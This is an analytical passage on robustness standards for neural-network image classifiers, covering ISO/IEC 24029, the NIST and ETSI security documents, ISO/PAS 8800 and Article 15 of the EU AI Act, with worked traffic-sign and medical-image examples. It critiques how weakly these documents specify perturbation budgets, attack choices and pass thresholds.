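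## How ISO/IEC 24029 turns robustness into measurable properties (from 2021)

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks, written by a joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. Part 1 (2021) surveys test methods, Part 2 (2023) covers mathematical proofs, and Part 3, still a draft in spring 2026, covers statistical tests. The series starts from measurable or provable properties of a network's output, whereas DIN SPEC 92001-2 starts from the threats to a product.

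### A definition that no laboratory can test

The series defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", a phrase from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI. The European Defence Agency quotes this definition but adds that the performance is "as intended by their developers". The vocabulary defines performance broadly, as a "measurable result" that may be quantitative or qualitative (ISO/IEC, 2022).

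A laboratory testing a traffic-sign classifier could not tell from this definition whether to measure accuracy or speed, because both are measurable results. It could also never finish testing, because a note in Part 1 extends "any circumstances" even to hardware failures.

The word "maintain" causes a different problem. If the 43 classes of German sign are equally common, a classifier that answers "50 km/h" to every image is right about 2% of the time. Its performance never drops, even in fog or under attack, so it meets the definition better than any useful classifier does.

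ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model that lists the characteristics a buyer can specify for an AI system, slightly narrows the definition of robustness. A draft of the model (ISO/IEC, 2022) replaced "ability" with "degree". Wang and colleagues see this as strengthening the demand for a measurable level, though the definition gives no scale. The draft also lists circumstances the definition covers, including "unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid" inputs, so optimised attacks fall under robustness.

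The quality model places robustness under reliability, next to availability and fault tolerance. Wang and colleagues point out that a draft of ISO/IEC 22989 instead makes reliability a part of robustness. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier who promises reliability also promises robustness under the quality model, but not necessarily under the draft.

The draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, changes "level of performance" to "level of functional correctness", the degree to which the system gives correct results with the needed precision. For a classifier, this suggests measuring accuracy. The draft keeps the words "under any circumstances", although according to a note in it, AI systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. The enquiry on the draft closed on 12 March 2026.

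Its table of characteristics also lists "resistance" under security, so two teams could each leave adversarial testing to the other, as could also happen with the two halves of DIN SPEC 92001-2.

### Part 1: three kinds of evidence

Part 1, which ISO/IEC (2021) published in March 2021, is a technical report and so contains no requirements. It sorts the ways of assessing robustness into three groups:

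- Statistical methods measure performance on a specified data set. For the sign classifier, the tester could count how many of 1,000 attacked photographs it misreads.
- Formal methods prove a property for every input in a domain. A verifier could prove that no change of up to 4/255 alters the answer for one photograph.
- Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. Engineers could drive past a sign with stickers on it and judge whether the car reacts acceptably.

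ISO/IEC separates statistical from empirical methods because another laboratory can reproduce a statistical result, while an empirical one may depend on someone's judgement. Adversarial testing includes both kinds of method, since AutoAttack is statistical and adaptive attacks are empirical. Part 1 describes using both kinds together as usually necessary, which supports requiring both kinds of attack.

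The report also sets out a workflow in which the organisation states its robustness goals and how it will measure them, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. Each goal has to be specific. ISO/IEC gives the example of a goal that is too vague: a network "has to be robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been ...". A network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on which dissimilar inputs the tester picks.

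If the system fails, the organisation returns to an earlier step, where it may change the test plan or "modify or add metrics". This makes sense when the test was badly designed, but it also lets a developer whose classifier fails under PGD switch to a measure that the classifier passes. Part 1 is only a survey, so it does not prevent this.

Its treatment of adversarial examples is brief and mostly sound. ISO/IEC calls them built-in errors that are not simple to fix and notes that known remedies work only to a certain degree. It adds that if a test reveals such an error, the system can signal a problem when the same pattern reappears. Such a warning offers little protection against an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every image.

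### Part 2: properties that hold over a domain

As a full International Standard, Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) can contain requirements marked by "shall". These requirements apply to the assessment, not the network, so a company can follow Part 2 correctly and prove that its network is fragile.

The central concept is the domain, the set of possible inputs, which the organisation must describe using clearly defined attributes. One example is a face-recognition system whose domain includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. The attributes should have bounds, because a verifier cannot do calculations over a domain defined only as "all photographs of faces".

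Four properties describe how a network behaves over a domain.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. It suits classifiers, which should usually give the same answer for similar images. ISO/IEC recommends it for any decision-making task, such as classification or identification.

Sensitivity is how much the output varies. It suits networks that produce a number. For example, the developer of a network that steers a car might require that faint noise never change the steering angle by more than one degree. A note under the definition describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output in response to an informative change in the input. This contradicts the definition and is presumably a mistake, since a sensitive network should respond when the input changes from a 3 to a 5.

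Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. In a photograph of a speed-limit sign, the pixels that form the number should matter more than the tree behind it. Someone still has to judge whether a ranking is acceptable, and a ranking for one photograph may not hold for the next.

Reachability is whether a system that acts repeatedly on a network's output can ever enter a particular set of states. For example, an aircraft that follows a network's turning advice might get too close to another aircraft. Each action changes the next input, so checking inputs one at a time is not enough.

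A robustness property can also be local or global. A local property concerns the surroundings of one test input. In ISO/IEC's example, a network must recognise a car in a photograph rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. The result does not extend to other photographs. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to specify when each input has a clear meaning, as in collision avoidance for aircraft.

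### A stability criterion written as a formula

A stability criterion is the rule that decides whether a stability property holds. Under Part 2, it shall define at least the domain, the possible output values and the stability property expected. For the sign classifier f and a photograph x, the carmaker could write:

- domain: all images x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 and every pixel value between 0 and 1
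- output values: the 43 classes of sign
- property: f(x + δ) = f(x) for every image in the domain

This is what the research literature calls a norm ball, described in the standard's terms. The carmaker chose the budget of 4/255, which is part of the domain.

Because a stable answer can still be wrong, the carmaker would do better to replace f(x) on the right-hand side with the correct label y. Part 2 lends some support to this change, because a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output and is suitable where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout the domain. The proof for handwritten digits at a budget of 0.4 therefore used a poor criterion, because people read many of the permitted images as other digits.

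The criterion also has to hold throughout its domain, not just for a set of examples such as the validation data. Correct answers on a million attacked photographs would not satisfy it, because the domain contains other images. But the domain can be as small as the region around one photograph, and a supplier could meet a stability criterion with a proof for that region alone, so a buyer should ask how many domains the supplier checked and how it chose them. A certified accuracy of 66% on 1,000 test images means 660 separate criteria of this kind held.

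ISO/IEC distinguishes between closed and open questions. A closed question, such as "is the variation under this threshold?", has a yes-or-no answer. An open question, such as "what is the largest stable domain?", is answered with a quantity.

The small network from the section on proofs shows how they are related. Its margin is h₁ − h₂ − 0.4, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its input is (0.6, 0.4). With a budget of ε, x₂ can fall to 0.4 − ε. The lowest margin in each case is then:

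- h₂ on: 2x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.4 − 2ε
- h₂ off: x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.6 − 2ε

Both are positive when ε is below 0.2. The answer to the closed question "is the answer stable at this budget?" is therefore yes at 0.15 and no at 0.25. The answer to the open question is "at every budget below 0.2", which also answers the closed question for every budget.

For a large network, a verifier can estimate the largest perturbation size at which the output stays stable by testing one size at a time. If it proves stability at 4/255 and finds a counterexample at 8/255, it tries 6/255 next. This takes several verification runs for each image, and the search stalls whenever the verifier returns "unknown".

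Part 2 describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network but sometimes difficult to use on large ones. Calling them applicable to all types is optimistic, given the traffic-sign results in the 2026 verification competition. A carmaker whose verifier returns "unknown" for most signs has to rely on tests, which Part 3 covers.

### Part 3: thresholds before the test

The enquiry draft of Part 3 is dated 8 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The enquiry closed on 28 April 2026, and the wording could still change at that point.

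The draft fixes the main weakness of Part 1's workflow by requiring the organisation to set the decision rule before it has the result. At the start of a project, the organisation shall document its robustness objectives and how it will measure them. It shall also define thresholds and justify them in writing. Later, it shall test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Each part of the domain has its own threshold. If the organisation treats stop signs as a separate part, this could prevent a good average from hiding poor results on them.

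An exception weakens the rule by letting an organisation that set no threshold at the start define one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". Suppose the carmaker finds during development that its classifier reads 62% of attacked signs correctly. It could then set the threshold at 60%, justify this as what current technology achieves, and pass. In the worked example for DIN SPEC 92001-2, the 70% threshold reflected the harm that a misread sign can do, because it came from a limit on how often an attack may make the car drive incorrectly. The 60% threshold would also be set before the final test, but it would not take that harm into account.

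The standard is less strict about the perturbation budget than about the threshold. It only recommends (*should*) that the organisation describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of the perturbations. A threshold means little without a budget, because almost any network stays accurate if the permitted change is small enough.

The draft offers two ways of finding perturbations to test. An organisation can work top-down, breaking the domain into conditions such as weather, lighting and road state, or bottom-up, collecting failures from the field and looking for kinds of perturbation it had missed. Neither is likely to identify optimised noise, which is not a driving condition and may never have appeared in the organisation's failure reports. The threat analysis in DIN SPEC 92001-2 fills this gap, and an organisation could use the two documents together.

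The decision rule also makes no allowance for sampling error, which is surprising in a document on statistical methods. The system counts as robust if the measured value is below the threshold. If the threshold is 30% and a classifier misreads exactly 30% of all attacked signs, it would pass about 49% of the time on a random sample of 1,000 signs. The carmaker's rule of 725 survivors reduced that risk to 4.5%. Part 1 had at least listed "an appropriate statistical test" as part of the decision.

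### Five ways to measure robustness

The draft describes five kinds of measure:

| Measure | What the tester computes | Use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | How much performance falls between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted test | The share of test cases in which a chosen perturbation causes a failure | Pass if the share is below the threshold |
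| Separability | An estimated lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Comparing models |
| Failure probability | The probability that the network violates a robustness property | Pass if it is below a critical value |
| Curvature | How strongly the surface formed by the network's outputs bends | Comparing models |

Separability and curvature should serve only to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. This restriction is also a recommendation, because it is worded with "should".

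**Performance drop** can rank the worse of two models higher. The top CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 RobustBench ranking had 92.23% ordinary accuracy and 66.58% under attack at 8/255, a drop of 25.65 percentage points. The network with certified training that reached 57.19% ordinary and 35.49% certified accuracy at the same budget has a drop of at most 21.7 points. With a threshold of 25 points, the second network passes and the first fails, even though the first classified more images correctly under attack than the second does without one. The classifier that always outputs "50 km/h" would score best, with a drop of zero. An organisation that uses this measure should therefore also set a minimum accuracy under attack.

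The draft is also somewhat unclear about whether attacks fall inside or outside the intended domain. It classes adversarial robustness as robustness within that domain and lists adversarial testing as an example of measuring a performance drop, but its threshold rule for performance drops compares data from inside the domain with data from outside it.

**Targeted tests** count failures directly, which avoids the problem with the drop. ISO/IEC's examples come from CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester swaps neighbouring letters in a sentence, or adds a random web address to the end of a social-media post, and checks whether the output changes. Because the test only compares two outputs, it needs no labelled data, but it also can't show whether either output is correct. An organisation therefore has to measure ordinary accuracy as well.

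**Separability** is based on the idea that a network is more robust if its classes lie far apart. The method that the draft cites estimates how steeply the network's scores can change near an input, using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates extremes from limited samples. If the correct class leads by 1 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the answer is safe up to a distance of 0.5. But if the estimate misses a nearby point where the lead shrinks by 4 per unit, the guaranteed distance is only 0.25. Because the method can overstate the safe distance in this way, its result is unsuitable as a pass mark. Comparisons between networks can also be wrong, because a network that masks its gradient may look flat wherever the method samples it.

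**Failure probability** approaches include the multi-level splitting method of Webb and colleagues, which covers random perturbations but not optimised ones. ISO/IEC states that these approaches are not sound, meaning that they provide no guarantees.

Under the same heading, the draft suggests measuring the uncertainty of a network's answers by their Shannon entropy, with lower entropy across all predictions suggesting greater robustness. But networks often give wrong answers to adversarial examples with low entropy. When GoogLeNet misclassified the altered panda photograph as a gibbon, its confidence rose from 57.7% to 99.3%. The entropy therefore fell from at least 0.98 bits to at most 0.13 bits, whatever the probabilities of the other 999 classes. By this measure, the wrong answer looks far more robust than the right one. Entropy may still help to detect blurred or unusual images, but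 it should not count as evidence of robustness against an optimising attacker.

**Curvature** analysis assumes that real data lie on a manifold, a comparatively simple surface within the space of all possible inputs. A network that maps this surface to a less curved one should then be more robust. The draft relies on one 2024 paper for the method and allows its use only if the assumption is valid.

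### Two sentences on adversarial attacks

The draft's own passage on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences at the end of the clause on choosing data sets. The tester can compute the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when a "fixed maximum input perturbation" is allowed. The tester can produce the perturbations with FGSM, PGD or "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis". The passage doesn't require or recommend any of this, because "can" expresses a possibility in ISO and IEC documents.

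The measure is a good choice. If the tester counts all the images, it equals 100% minus the robust accuracy measured by the attack, and it avoids the problem of the performance drop. But the passage does not specify a norm or whether images that the network misclassifies without an attack count as failures.

The choice of attacks is much weaker. At 8/255, the hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 43.9% of images under FGSM, 54.2% under twenty steps of PGD and 56.0% under AutoAttack. If the maximum allowed error rate were 50%, a developer could pass by choosing FGSM. Such a test should include FGSM only to check for masked gradients.

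PGD is a reasonable minimum for a network with useful gradients, but the passage gives no step size, number of steps or number of restarts. PGD can also fail against networks that mask their gradients, such as k-Winners-Take-All. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, may help in designing an attack, but it is not an established way of producing adversarial examples. The draft cites no work that uses it to produce them.

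The draft's 18 references include neither AutoAttack nor the adaptive attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, although both were more than five years old. The words "such as" do leave room for better attacks, and a list of named tools would soon be out of date. Instead of naming tools, the subcommittee could require at least one attack that does not use gradients and one designed for the particular network and its defences, with the lowest accuracy taken as the result.

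Retesting needs a similar addition. The draft requires a re-evaluation to reproduce the initial verification and to record how the network and its domain have changed. Repeating the old test is the right comparison for fog or worn signs, but it would miss any attack method published since the first test, which may be the most important change.

### What the organisation still has to decide

The table compares the three parts with the seven elements of a testable requirement. Part 1 only describes options, so its column shows what it covers rather than what it requires.

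| Element | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Surveys measures for different tasks | The organisation defines the stability property | The organisation shall specify it |
| Input domain | Test data should span the conditions of interest | Shall have clearly defined attributes | The organisation shall define and document it |
| Perturbation set | Left to the test plan | Part of the domain, with bounds that the organisation chooses | The organisation should describe and justify it |
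| Attacker assumptions | Adversarial examples appear as a known problem | A proof covers any attacker who stays within the domain | None specified |
| Test procedure | A workflow and three groups of methods | A choice of formal methods | Five measures, with FGSM and PGD as possible attacks |
| Sample | Left to the test plan | The organisation chooses the inputs for local properties | Data shall be representative, but no size is given |
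| Acceptance threshold | Depends on the case | The organisation sets it in a closed question | The organisation shall set and justify it before the test |

The organisation therefore chooses both the perturbation budget and the pass mark. According to Part 1, this is because different organisations and situations need different goals and measures. The series covers images, speech, text, time series and tables. One example in Part 3 is a German speech recognition system that may have to cope with background noise, rare words or Austrian German. A pixel budget does not apply to this system, and limiting changes to the sound wave would not represent how an Austrian speaker differs.

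This argument justifies leaving the numbers out of a general standard, but it does not make the results comparable. Part 2 allows networks to be compared by a stability criterion only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same domain and proves the same objective. Two companies that choose their domains independently will rarely meet these conditions, even if both make traffic-sign classifiers. Wang and colleagues name standardised certification procedures or benchmarks as an open need for this reason.

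There is also a conflict of interest, because the organisation under assessment sets its own pass mark. Under the draft of Part 3, a network "shall be considered robust" if it meets the organisation's threshold, however lenient. An auditor can challenge the written justification, but the draft gives no number to compare the threshold with.

Reference conditions would solve part of the problem without imposing one threshold on everyone. Car makers publish fuel consumption for a standard driving cycle, although few people drive that way. Makers of image classifiers could report robust accuracy at a few fixed budgets under a fixed set of attacks, alongside their own product-specific tests. They could also use the open form of Part 2's question and publish, for each test image, the largest budget at which robustness was proved and the smallest at which an attack succeeded. A buyer could then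 apply a stricter budget than the manufacturer's and count how many images still pass.

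## Security baselines and sector safety standards (from 2023)

A company that follows ISO/IEC 24029 chooses its own perturbation budget and pass mark. It might look for both in a security standard, which is based on what attackers do, or in a safety standard for its industry, which is based on how often a system is allowed to fail.

### What ENISA found missing

Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote the review *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to look for gaps in AI security standards. They list evasion as an attack on a system's integrity and compare an adversarial example to an optical illusion for the algorithm.

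Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, can reduce many of its risks. Adversarial examples are a hard case for this argument. ISO/IEC 27001 may help a carmaker keep its sign classifier's parameters secret, but an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign without breaking into anything. The camera photographs the sign, and the classifier receives what looks like an ordinary input. They also point out that compliance with the standard applies to the organisation, not the system, so a certificate would not show whether anyone had attacked the classifier.

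The review found that existing standards did not fully reflect the nature of machine learning, especially in their metrics and test procedures. It described measuring and certifying adversarial robustness as an active research topic, and predicted that early documents such as Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 would need regular updates.

The review suggests that users who know a system's normal error rates could treat a sudden change as a sign of an attack, but acknowledges that this works better against massive attacks than against specific ones. If a classifier normally misreads about 100 in 10,000 signs, chance alone moves that count by about 10 either way, so five extra errors caused by an attacker would not stand out.

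### NIST's taxonomy and its warnings

NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. Evasion happens after training, violates the system's integrity, and requires control over the input. Each class has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. A contract or test report can cite these identifiers instead of including its own definitions.

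NIST defines white-box attacks more broadly than usual. Its definition assumes full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and NIST describes it as covering adaptive attacks. A contract that specifies "white-box attacks as defined by NIST" therefore gives the tester a reason to demand a description of the defences as well as the parameters. The contract still has to state how much time the tester spends using that knowledge.

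NIST also uses "evasion" to cover more than optimised perturbations. Its real-world examples include more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. NIST describes no optimised perturbation in either case. A supplier could truthfully claim to have tested for evasion after trying only wigs and masks, so a buyer who cares about optimised perturbations has to specify them.

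The taxonomy includes universal perturbations, each a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images, often across networks with different architectures. A test that searches for the worst perturbation of each image covers them in principle, because a universal pattern within the perturbation limit is one of the permitted changes. They matter more for the risk analysis, since an attacker can compute the pattern once and reuse it on images they haven't seen.

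NIST is pessimistic about defences. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three classes that have proved resilient, but all of them reduce accuracy or require more computation. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but NIST says no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms. (Formal verification proves something much narrower, usually about one image and one perturbation budget.) Developers therefore adopt many defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

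NIST also says that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes research results "routinely incomparable". Results are easier to compare in small-image classification than in most other tasks, because RobustBench tests every model in the same way.

NIST still considers testing worthwhile because it can close off many attacks and make attacks take more effort. But organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may need "practices and measures beyond adversarial testing". The report sets no pass mark because NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should use this evidence to decide whether to use a system.

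### ETSI's duty to withstand attacks

The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains requirements and sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. It is separate from prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for the EU AI Act.

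ETSI's AI cyber security standard builds on guidelines from British and American security agencies and on a UK government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. An earlier version, published in April 2025 as a technical specification, contained 13 principles, with 72 more detailed principles under them (ETSI, 2025).

ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended results. Optimised perturbations clearly fit this definition. These provisions affect them most:

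| Provision | What the developer or operator has to do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design and implement systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks" | shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage security risks | shall |
| 5.1.3-1 | Cover attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference" | should |
| 5.1.3-2 | Tell operators about threats that the developer cannot resolve | shall |
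| 5.2.2-2 | Apply controls against attacks through a programming interface (API) | shall |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test released models "as part of a security assessment process" | shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | should |
| 5.4.1-2 | Test a major update as if it were a new model | should |

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest to a robustness requirement, and it applies to the product. No known image classifier meets it if it is read literally, since even the best ImageNet model on RobustBench fails on about 38% of images at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Any classifier with some kind of defence meets it if it is read loosely. ETSI presumably does not intend the literal reading, because it acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite the controls. But the standard gives no budget, attack or threshold from which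 an assessor could work out how much resistance is enough.

The examples in provision 5.1.3-1 leave out evasion. They are data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which extract information about that data. The words "such as" allow for other attacks, but a team that copied the list into its threat analysis would miss evasion by stickers or computed noise.

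The testing provision is easy to satisfy. A developer could run the one-step fast gradient sign method as part of its security assessment, record the result and release the model. An assessor could object that the test was weak, but nothing in the provision would support that objection.

Provision 5.1.3-2 may be more useful than the duty to withstand attacks. It requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to then inform end-users. Adversarial examples are such a threat for image classifiers, since nobody knows how to remove them completely. ETSI recommends that the notice describe the risks and possible effects in detail. An auditor can easily check whether the notice exists, and a carmaker could ask its supplier to include the measured robust accuracy.

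To counter attacks through an API, ETSI suggests limiting how often customers can use the model. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch a 1,000-query attack to ten days, or one day for an attacker with ten accounts. The limit would not affect someone who bought a car containing the model and extracted the network, or someone who computed the perturbation on another model.

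ETSI TS 104 216, a companion document on conformance assessment, could provide more exact tests. ETSI cites it for guidance on how to evaluate systems against the provisions, but the reference is informative, so under the standard's own rules conformance does not depend on it. A developer would therefore have to meet a perturbation budget in the companion document only if a customer or a law required it.

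### The ISO/IEC guide to AI threats

In October 2026, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, a guide to AI-specific attacks that was still at the preparatory stage when Bezombes and colleagues wrote their review. According to its scope, the guide aims to provide information about the consequences of such threats and about ways to detect and mitigate them. A supplier's claim to comply with it therefore does not show that a product reached any particular level of robustness.

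According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the guide covers at least a dozen threats, including evasion, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets they affect. This makes the guide a better checklist for threat analysis than ETSI's three examples.

ISO27001security describes detecting attacks as a focal point of the guide. However, NIST cites a result by Tramèr that designing a detector for adversarial examples is equivalent to robust classification, which is itself hard.

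### Road vehicles and the tolerable failure rate

Safety engineers ask how often a system may fail before the risk becomes unreasonable. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this approach to AI in mass-produced vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a sign in low sun.

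Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to build an assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The document sets no numerical requirements because, ISO explains, AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" to guarantee an acceptably low risk. It has clauses on refining the definition of the input space, restricting how often the AI's output is inadequate, and designing metrics and thresholds. The hazard analysis takes place earlier, for the whole vehicle.

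An invented calculation for the sign classifier shows how a requirement can follow from such an analysis. Suppose the carmaker tolerates one dangerous speed error per million speed-limit signs, and the map check again catches nine out of ten misreadings. Then

tolerable misreading rate × 0.10 = 1 / 1,000,000

The classifier is allowed to misread at most one sign in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, the carmaker could test it on about 300,000 independent signs with no errors, because a classifier that misreads exactly one in 100,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. The signs have to represent the conditions in which the car will drive, which is why the input space is defined first.

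This method suits fog and dirt, whose frequency engineers can measure. It breaks down with an attacker. The classifier in the earlier worked requirement may misread up to 30% of attacked signs. If it does, one attacked sign in every 30,000 uses up the entire allowance:

(1 / 30,000) × 0.30 = 1 / 100,000

The test drive cannot show whether attacks will stay below that level. If nobody is attacking signs during the test drive, none of the 300,000 will carry a computed sticker. If someone later publishes a pattern that works on every car with the same network, the failure rate will rise even though neither the car nor the weather has changed. The carmaker therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy under attack and a security analysis of how common attacks might become.

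The published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not mention deliberate attacks. ISO lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as the sources of risk. An adversarial example produces an inadequate output, so an engineer could include attackers in the argument, but the list does not prompt this. The introduction's table of related publications includes other AI and vehicle-safety documents but no cybersecurity standard. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article, nevertheless reports that the document stresses integrating cybersecurity measures.

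The August 2024 draft also lists "robust learning" among the training measures. That label could cover training on foggy pictures or training on adversarial examples, so an assessor should ask which the developer used.

### Why redundancy can fail under attack

Vehicle designers often reduce risk by adding a second component that does the same job, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers such architectural redundancy. If two sign classifiers each misread one sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both misread the same sign once in a million signs.

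Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the networks' errors under attack are not independent. If a third of the stickers that fool one classifier also fool the other, the second classifier has a one in three chance of failing on an attacked sign that the first has misread, instead of one in 1,000. An attacker who knows about both classifiers can optimise a sticker against the pair and raise that chance further.

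Using different sensors may help less than expected. NIST reports that combining several types of data does not necessarily protect a model when an attacker alters only one, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several at once. A safety case that relies on redundancy should therefore include a test in which the attacker optimises against all the redundant components together. The map check in the worked example needs the same scrutiny, because the calculation assumes that an attack leaves the map unaffected.

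### What an assessor could accept

None of these documents gives an assessor a number that a camera-based model has to reach. They do differ in the evidence they would put in front of the assessor:

| Document | Evidence a developer could present | What the assessor still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A threat analysis, a security test report and notices about unresolved threats | How much resistance counts as withstanding an attack |
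| ISO/IEC 27090 | A record of how the team considered evasion and chose its defences | Whether those defences work |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument that connects test results to a tolerable risk for the vehicle | Whether the argument includes an attacker |

The test standard IEEE 3129, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), could supply the measurements. It provides test specifications and indicators for both common corruptions and adversarial attacks. Having both in one document reduces the risk that a safety team and a security team each leave the attacks to the other. A carmaker that cites the standard should still write the perturbation budget, the attacks and their settings, and the pass mark into its contract, so that the supplier knows which result it has to achieve.

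For the sign classifier, the assessor could combine the two approaches. The security analysis would identify the attackers and justify the choice of perturbations, and the vehicle's safety analysis would set the threshold. The laboratory would run AutoAttack, an adaptive attack and physical sticker tests. It would run them on the version installed in the car, because NIST warns that compressing a network can make it less robust.

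The claim in the assurance argument should specify the attacks and the budget, as the worked requirement does. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on re-evaluating the argument periodically while vehicles are in use. The carmaker could use those reviews to repeat the tests with newly published attacks, even if no failure has occurred on the road.

Where a proof of robustness is possible, as with the small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it is stronger evidence than testing with attacks. NIST notes that formal methods are so expensive that fields such as avionics use them mainly where regulations require them. Most proofs for image models hold only near the images checked, so the assessor of a camera-based model will have to rely mostly on attacks.

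The result then depends on who carries out the attacks. Bezombes and colleagues found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and described the competence of those who audit, certify and test AI systems. ETSI recommends but does not require independent testers with relevant skills. A skilled outside team can reduce a developer's score from half to almost nothing, as happened with the k-Winners-Take-All defence.

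## The EU AI Act and its draft standards (from 2024)

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes resistance to adversarial examples a legal requirement for some systems. Article 15 requires every high-risk AI system to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment or law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a medical device.

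According to Mondaq's legal update *EU AI Act News*, the Act has limited direct application to motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, and relies on the laws for those sectors to adopt its requirements. Article 15 therefore largely does not cover a traffic-sign classifier in a car. It can cover a classifier that detects kidney cancer in microscope images of tissue, if the maker sells it as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

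### Robustness in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Article 15(4) covers robustness. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. It also covers systems that keep learning after release, because their own biased outputs could become training data.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must also take measures against problems specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

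Nolte and colleagues conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions of performance. The paragraphs differ in the causes they cover. If a dirty microscope lens makes the cancer classifier miss a tumour, paragraph 4 applies. If someone computes a similar change to the image, paragraph 5 applies. A laboratory that receives only the altered image may be unable to tell which cause was responsible.

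Paragraph 5 also demands less than paragraph 4. It requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks, which is weaker than paragraph 4's "as resilient as possible". Suppose the maker of the cancer classifier has two versions. The ordinary version is right on 95% of unaltered images and 20% of attacked ones, and the hardened version on 88% and 55%. If the wording of paragraph 4 applied to attacks, it would favour the hardened version. But by Goodfellow's formula for accuracy in use, the ordinary version makes fewer errors unless attackers alter more than one image in six. Under paragraph 5, the maker could reasonably keep the ordinary version and strictly control who can change the image files.

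The Act also leaves unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a hospital that alters its own images to support a false insurance claim, since the hospital is the system's legitimate user. It describes adversarial examples as inputs that cause the *model* to make a mistake, but its requirement applies to the *system*. Most attack tests measure only the model, but if a pathologist checks every image, the model can fail while the diagnosis stays correct.

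Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity. If adversarial examples legally count as a cybersecurity issue, the paragraph does not clearly cover RobustBench, the best-developed benchmark in the field.

Article 13 may help buyers more, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A hospital could use it to ask which attacks and what perturbation budget the provider used in testing.

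### What a harmonised standard adds

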